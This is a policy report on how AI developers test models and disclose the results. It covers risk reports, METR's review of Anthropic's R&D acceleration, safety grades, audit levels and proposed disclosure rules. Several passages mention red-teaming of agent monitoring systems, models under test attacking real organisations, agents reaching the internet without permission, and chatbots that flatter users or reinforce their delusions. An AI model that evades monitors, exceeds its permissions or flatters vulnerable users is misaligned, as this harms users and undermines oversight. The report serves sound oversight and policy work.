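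Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic publishes a separate risk report about twice a year. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company used its second report to disclose an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. It retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but readers of its earlier assurances could not have known about the gap.

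Some of the reasoning is easier to follow than it was in 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, into eight numbered claims, so critics can dispute a particular step. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. OpenAI also expanded the Astra system card's account of its tests' limitations, but only after publishing the card.

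METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and framing. METR also noted that much of the evidence behind the report was not public.

Elicitation has improved at some companies. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. But the institute wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to adopt measurable danger thresholds, so companies have largely not met Stein-Perlman's request to say what would change their minds.

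Better models have also made some tests less useful. By August 2026, models did so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research that the scores could no longer rule out much. Anthropic had to rely more on indirect evidence, such as surveys and the overall pace of progress, which outsiders find harder to check.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six subject areas and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

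The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to test results. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, trials with human participants, outside testing, independent review and rewards for finding flaws.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | C+ | B− |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C+ | B− |
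| **Meta** | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | D− | F | D |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | F | D |
| **xAI** | F | D− | D |
| **DeepSeek** | F | F | D− |
| **Mistral** | F | F | D− |

Large gaps between companies' scores are informative. Seven experts looking at the same evidence rated three companies' risk assessment well above that of the other six, and even those three earned only a C+. Small gaps mean little, such as the one between Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3. If the six areas count equally, one expert could reverse their order by changing one grade from a D to a C.

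The overall grade is a poor guide to whether a company's test results are reliable, because it also reflects matters such as military contracts and whistleblower protection. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but the institute had since added indicators on military use and major incidents, so the fall does not show that OpenAI's testing got worse. Even the information sharing grade depends partly on which voluntary commitments a company has signed and its position on regulation, so a company could score well on it and still omit a worrying test result.

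Low grades may also partly reflect missing information, since Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. The experts judged how companies test but did not repeat their dangerous-capability tests. The index can therefore show that a company follows better testing practices than its rivals, but not that a particular test score is correct. Its evidence predates the July discoveries that models under test had attacked real organisations.

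### How much access outside testers need

Outsiders can check a score properly only if the developer gives them access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Question the model, with and without safeguards, and read its written reasoning | Also train it further and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also inspect and alter its internal workings |
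| **Information** | Basic facts about training data, safeguards and the company's own tests | Also detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | Also full internal test reports and transcripts |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suggested use** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Major jumps, or when release depends on the result |

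Testers with deeper access to a model can find abilities that ordinary questioning misses. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous answer to a question. A tester who asks it 20 times has about a 67% chance of never seeing that answer, but one who can see the model's probabilities for possible answers may find it at once. Further training can also bring out abilities that a model does not normally display.

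Charnock and colleagues consider AL1, the lowest level of access, to be the minimum under the EU's code of practice. Yet outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could already offer AL2, but they found no case of outside testers receiving AL3's full access to the internals of a closed model. They relied on public information, so they may have missed confidential arrangements.

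Developers worry that testers could leak trade secrets or ways around safeguards. The concern is reasonable. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers work through a controlled connection, so the model never leaves the developer's servers.

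Outside testing also has benefits. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and published the results in March 2026. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

### Frontier AI auditing

Testing a model cannot show whether the company keeps it secure or ignores its own safety staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would also examine models that only the company's staff can use. Illinois's mandatory audits, by contrast, will mainly check whether developers follow their own frameworks.

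Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what a tester receives. Brundage and colleagues instead propose four assurance levels, which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
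- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still less on trust.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

The two highest levels are not yet feasible. For now, even a careful audit cannot assure readers that a determined developer has hidden nothing.

An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes its model, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. They also propose a separate body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Several members of the group work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from greater demand for audits.

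### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

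The public sentence was accurate if the estimate was right, but many readers would not have guessed that the number was so close to two. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

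METR had access for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR had far more time and information than most outside testers, but it neither requested nor received permission to use the unreleased models, so it could not check for itself what they could do.

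Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase.

One part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. METR gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure, but the range accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR gave less weight to informal polls in which staff said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times faster. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may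 still have to wait for a model to finish training.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it had withheld confidential details that might speed up rival developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

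The safety reason is plausible, because a method that speeds up one developer's research would probably help its rivals. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

#### What readers can conclude

The terms of the assessment make METR's main conclusion more credible than a company's own statement. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR takes no payment for such work, though it depends on developers for access and computing credits. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

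Readers can therefore reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress had sped up considerably, but should treat "twice as fast" as a rough estimate. A sceptic could argue from the public benchmark evidence alone that the increase was small. The case for a larger increase depends partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". That evidence may not all support the same conclusion, since METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

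The number of redactions is a poor measure of a review's independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an October review by METR from which Anthropic removed nothing. But Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, and METR had seen only the company's internal risk report. If a developer vetoes an unfavourable review, readers may never learn that it existed.

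METR's criticism also does not show that Anthropic's reports are less reliable than its rivals'. METR found the understatement because Anthropic let it compare the public report with the private one. In a pilot earlier in 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR information about the risks of AI agents inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a developer that never lets an outsider compare its public and private reports can understate its results with much less risk of being caught.

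## How environmental disclosure rules could be adapted to AI evaluations

A developer that finds a danger through an optional test usually decides for itself whom to tell and when. Since 2024, researchers have proposed procedures that would settle both before anyone runs the test. Some of the ideas come from cybersecurity and others from the history of tobacco, oil and pesticides.

### The existing proposals

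O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted a procedure that security researchers use to report software flaws. A dual-use capability is something a model can do that could cause serious harm but may also help defenders, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. The procedure has four steps:

1. A finder discovers the capability. The finder may be the developer, an outside tester, an independent researcher or a government evaluator.
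2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally a government office, which decides how urgent it is.
3. The coordinator alerts defenders, who can reduce the harm. For a biological danger, these might include health agencies and companies that make DNA to order.
4. The defenders check the finding and prepare for it before the public hears about it.

In a worked example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer discovers during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the developer helps the government use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this works only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

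*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed broader and more routine reporting. Governments would receive the most information, including details of planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. A developer would see its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own. It might also pay a bond when it joined and get the money back in stages if it reported in good faith.

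Kolt and colleagues recognised that a duty to disclose test results might deter developers from testing rigorously, a problem called the testing paradox. They suggested legal safe harbours modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation.

A third set of proposals comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned after he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The report draws lessons from other industries. Tobacco and oil companies had good internal research on the harm their products caused, but told the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that outsiders must be able to verify what a company publishes, though they do not claim that AI companies have the same motives.

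Bommasani and colleagues' more encouraging examples include pesticide rules, which combine fines with help for farmers who adopt safer practices, and seat belts, which did not stop cars from being useful. The United States took nearly a decade to require seat belts after Volvo introduced the modern design in 1959, and the researchers warn that there will not be that much time to act on AI.

They recommend that reporting of AI incidents be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. Officials should start with a short list of reportable events and extend it as they learn. They also warn that a mandate does not guarantee reports, since compliance has been low in some compulsory systems, such as those for vaccine reactions.

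### What governments and companies have adopted

California has adopted the most. The California Legislature cited the California Report in SB 53, and the law firm ZwillGen finds the law draws extensively on it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's annual audits and 72-hour reporting deadline, but Illinois has since adopted both.

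New York had planned to define incidents by a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It later switched to California's definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

The Office of Emergency Services does part of the coordinator's job. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, although the public cannot request them. But O'Brien and colleagues wanted the coordinator to hear about dangerous capabilities before an incident. SB 53 does little to ensure that, apart from periodic summaries about internal use.

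O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to strengthen a reporting duty created by a 2023 executive order that is no longer in force. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily did something similar in December 2026, when they told the US government about weaknesses in internet cryptography before they told the public. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement resembles the sharing between developers that Kolt and colleagues proposed, but it did not initially include governments or independent experts.

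### A rule with five parts

Kolt and colleagues left open whether a date or a danger threshold should prompt a report. O'Brien and colleagues left the threshold to a future standard. Environmental rules suggest answers to both questions, and a rule for AI evaluations based on them could have five parts:

- **Trigger.** The developer reports any result that crosses a threshold set before the test, whether or not a law required the test. A catch-all clause, like the one in American chemical law, covers other information that reasonably supports the conclusion that there is a substantial risk.
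- **Recipient.** The first report goes to a government office and to whoever can reduce the harm soonest. Other affected parties and the public hear later if telling them at once would increase the danger.
- **Deadline.** As under EPA's Audit Policy, the period starts when any employee has reasonable grounds to think the result meets the trigger.
- **Content.** The report gives the finding, the test method, who may be at risk, what they can do and what is still unknown. It can be incomplete if it says when more will follow.
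- **Backstop.** The government office can demand the test records, order a repeat test and fine a developer that withholds a result.

A fixed trigger, such as the nuclear industry's 100-gallon threshold, lets staff report before anyone knows how serious the danger is. EPA's voluntary chemical programmes stalled partly because they had no regulatory backstop. SB 53 allows fines, but Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises it for requiring developers to disclose their intentions without verifying that they comply.

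### Two hypothetical results

**Hypothetical A.** A developer runs an optional test on a chatbot already in public use. A program simulates 1,000 users who show early signs of a delusion, such as believing that strangers are sending them coded messages. Each conversation runs to 200 messages. The chatbot reinforces the delusion in 20 conversations, or 2%. Researchers already run tests of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study that simulated how language models reinforce delusions.

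**Hypothetical B.** A developer tests an unreleased model's hacking skills on copies of real programs. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program that another company makes and many hospitals use. An outsider could use the flaw to read patients' records without a password.

The rule might apply as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| | A: Reinforced delusions | B: Flaw in another company's software |
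|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Reinforcement in at least 1% of long test conversations | A confirmed flaw that lets an outsider in without a password |
| **Recipient** | The regulator, then users and the public | The software's maker and the government coordinator, then hospitals, then the public |
| **Deadline** | 72 hours for the regulator and 30 days for users, even if the developer has not fixed the problem | 24 hours for the maker and coordinator; hospitals when a repair is ready; technical details after 90 days |
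| **Content** | The failure rate, test method, estimated number of users at risk and advice | Full details for the maker; instructions for hospitals |
| **Backstop** | The regulator can demand the transcripts and repeat the test | The coordinator can warn hospitals itself if the maker does nothing |

#### Applying the rule to the chatbot

The developer in Hypothetical A clearly has to report. With 20 failures in 1,000 conversations, the chatbot's true failure rate on this test is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%, above the 1% trigger. If the developer had run only 100 conversations and seen two failures, the range would be about 0.6% to 7%, and the developer could not be sure that the true rate was above the trigger. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of conversations.

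The disclosure rule also has to define which conversations count toward the failure rate. If the developer added 9,000 short conversations with no failures to a test of 1,000, the rate would fall from 2% to 0.2% without any change to the chatbot.

A fixed disclosure trigger cannot define what counts as reinforcing a delusion, because the same reply, such as "That sounds frightening," might comfort one user and confirm another's fears. Even the clinicians who rated OpenAI's models on mental health conversations often disagreed. The developer should therefore publish its grading instructions and let outside clinicians grade a sample of the responses.

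Estimating the harm to real users also takes judgement. Suppose 10 million people use the chatbot each week. If one in 1,000 has a long conversation like those in the test, a 2% failure rate implies about 200 reinforced delusions a week. If only one in 100,000 does, the same failure rate implies about two. The developer can estimate the share of users who have such conversations from its own records, but outsiders usually cannot.

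The developer can tell users about this result without helping an attacker, ideally through a notice shown during long conversations. But someone with a delusion may not believe the notice, so the developer also needs to announce the problem publicly to reach families and doctors. If the developer can fix the chatbot within days, one notice could cover both the problem and the repair.

The rule's main weakness is that a developer could avoid it by not running the test. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could be exempt from compulsory incident reports if they do enough testing before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but it would also remove reports of failures the tests missed. A safer reward would be a lower fine for a developer that finds and reports a problem itself, as under EPA's Audit Policy. Regulators could also require the test for any chatbot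 with many users.

#### Applying the rule to the software flaw

A fixed trigger works better in Hypothetical B because the developer can confirm the flaw by attacking its own copy of the program, and the program's maker can repeat the attack. Before the first report, neither has to estimate how many hospitals are at risk.

The maker hears first because usually no one else can repair the program. Bommasani and colleagues likewise recommend giving advance notice of specific vulnerabilities to those who can fix them. Warning hospitals early would let some disconnect the program, but a message to thousands of them would probably also reach attackers.

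If the maker does not answer, or if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, hospitals need a warning before a repair exists, although the warning can leave out the technical details. The coordinator is better placed than the developer to judge when to warn them and how much to say, because it may know about attacks elsewhere and has no commercial interest in announcing what the model can do.

The 90-day limit also needs exceptions, because it would be far too short for the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026. The coordinator should be able to extend the limit if it gives a reason and a new date.

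The test also shows that AI models can now find flaws like this one. The program's maker can do little with that information, but rival models may soon have the same ability, so governments and other AI developers could check those models and search other important programs for similar flaws.

One test could produce many reports, because a model that finds one software flaw may find hundreds more. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a coordinator with 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually. They expected most early reports to come from five to ten companies that tested their models about once a quarter. A small software company could not repair hundreds of flaws at once, so the coordinator would need to rank them, perhaps with a system like the one CISA uses to decide which software flaws need immediate action.

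### How far the comparison with water testing holds

#### The test method

Regulators can make water samples comparable by specifying how to fill the bottle. AI tests have more settings that affect the result, including the wording of the simulated user's messages, the number of attempts and the choice of grader.

Regulators could specify one version of the test for the fixed trigger and update it regularly. Developers might then train their models to pass that version, so regulators would have to keep some of the test conversations secret. Unlike the water-discharge rule on extra measurements, the catch-all clause would cover worrying results from other methods.

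#### The people at risk

A water utility knows which homes it supplies. The chatbot's developer can contact account holders but does not know which of them are vulnerable, and the developer in Hypothetical B may not know which hospitals use the program. Both developers can reach people indirectly, through public notices or the software's maker.

Affected people also need a way to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also point out that nobody has settled whether harm spread across many users counts as one incident or many. A trigger based on the failure rate in a test avoids that question.

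#### Help for attackers

Lead test results are safe to publish, but the details of a software flaw can help someone break into a hospital's computers. Staged disclosure reduces this danger but leaves some affected people uninformed for a while. If the coordinator receives the full report, it can check that the developer is withholding details only for safety reasons.

#### Repairs and borders

A water utility can take years to replace lead pipes, but an AI developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The developer can also cheaply rerun the test to check the fix. However, it cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

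Disclosure rules are harder to apply across borders. Bommasani and colleagues note that pesticides, building codes and seat belts are easier to regulate because their use is tied to a place, and that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. California can require a developer that operates there to report a flaw to a software company abroad, but it has much less power over a foreign developer that finds a similar flaw and tells nobody.

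### Whether a mandate would discourage voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum argues that compulsory reporting should cover only clearly defined, serious incidents. It warns that if the triggers are too broad, officials will receive so many reports that they miss the important ones, and companies will share fewer early warnings voluntarily. It would have companies report most near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) voluntarily. It also wants deadlines that allow time for analysis.

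Some of the Forum's argument has independent support. Bommasani and colleagues found that overly broad criteria had harmed other reporting systems, and O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to report too much if definitions are vague and the companies fear punishment for not reporting. But the Forum represents companies that a mandate would bind, and its brief gives no example of a mandate that reduced voluntary sharing.

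The case for mandatory disclosure is that developers hold most of the evidence and do not always want to share it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they can collect comprehensive data about their own systems but have poor incentives to share some of their findings. A voluntary agreement also lets a company choose what to share and with whom.

The disagreement is sharpest over near misses. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. Some researchers want to require reports of all AI incidents and near misses, partly because problems that look minor individually can add up to serious harm. The warning signs at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face are a reason to collect at least some near misses, since SB 53's definition of an incident would probably not have covered those signs.

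A mandate could catch warnings like those without covering every anomaly. "An agent under test reached the internet without permission" is specific enough to be a fixed trigger, and it would produce far fewer reports than a duty to report anything unusual. The Forum's objection applies more strongly to the catch-all clause, which regulators could soften by keeping the first report confidential and penalising only developers that knowingly withhold a serious risk. They could also accept a short first notice and allow more time for the analysis, which would meet the Forum's concern about deadlines while still informing affected parties.

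Reporting of other near misses could stay voluntary but be rewarded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose them. Liability protection should cover only the act of reporting. If it also covered the underlying harm, a developer could use an early report to escape claims from people its model later injured.

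A short list of triggers will miss some dangers, and officials can extend it sensibly only if someone tracks what it misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether officials publish records of how they received or handled specific AI incidents. California could publish such records without the confidential details, so that outsiders could compare the reports the state received with the incidents that became known in other ways.
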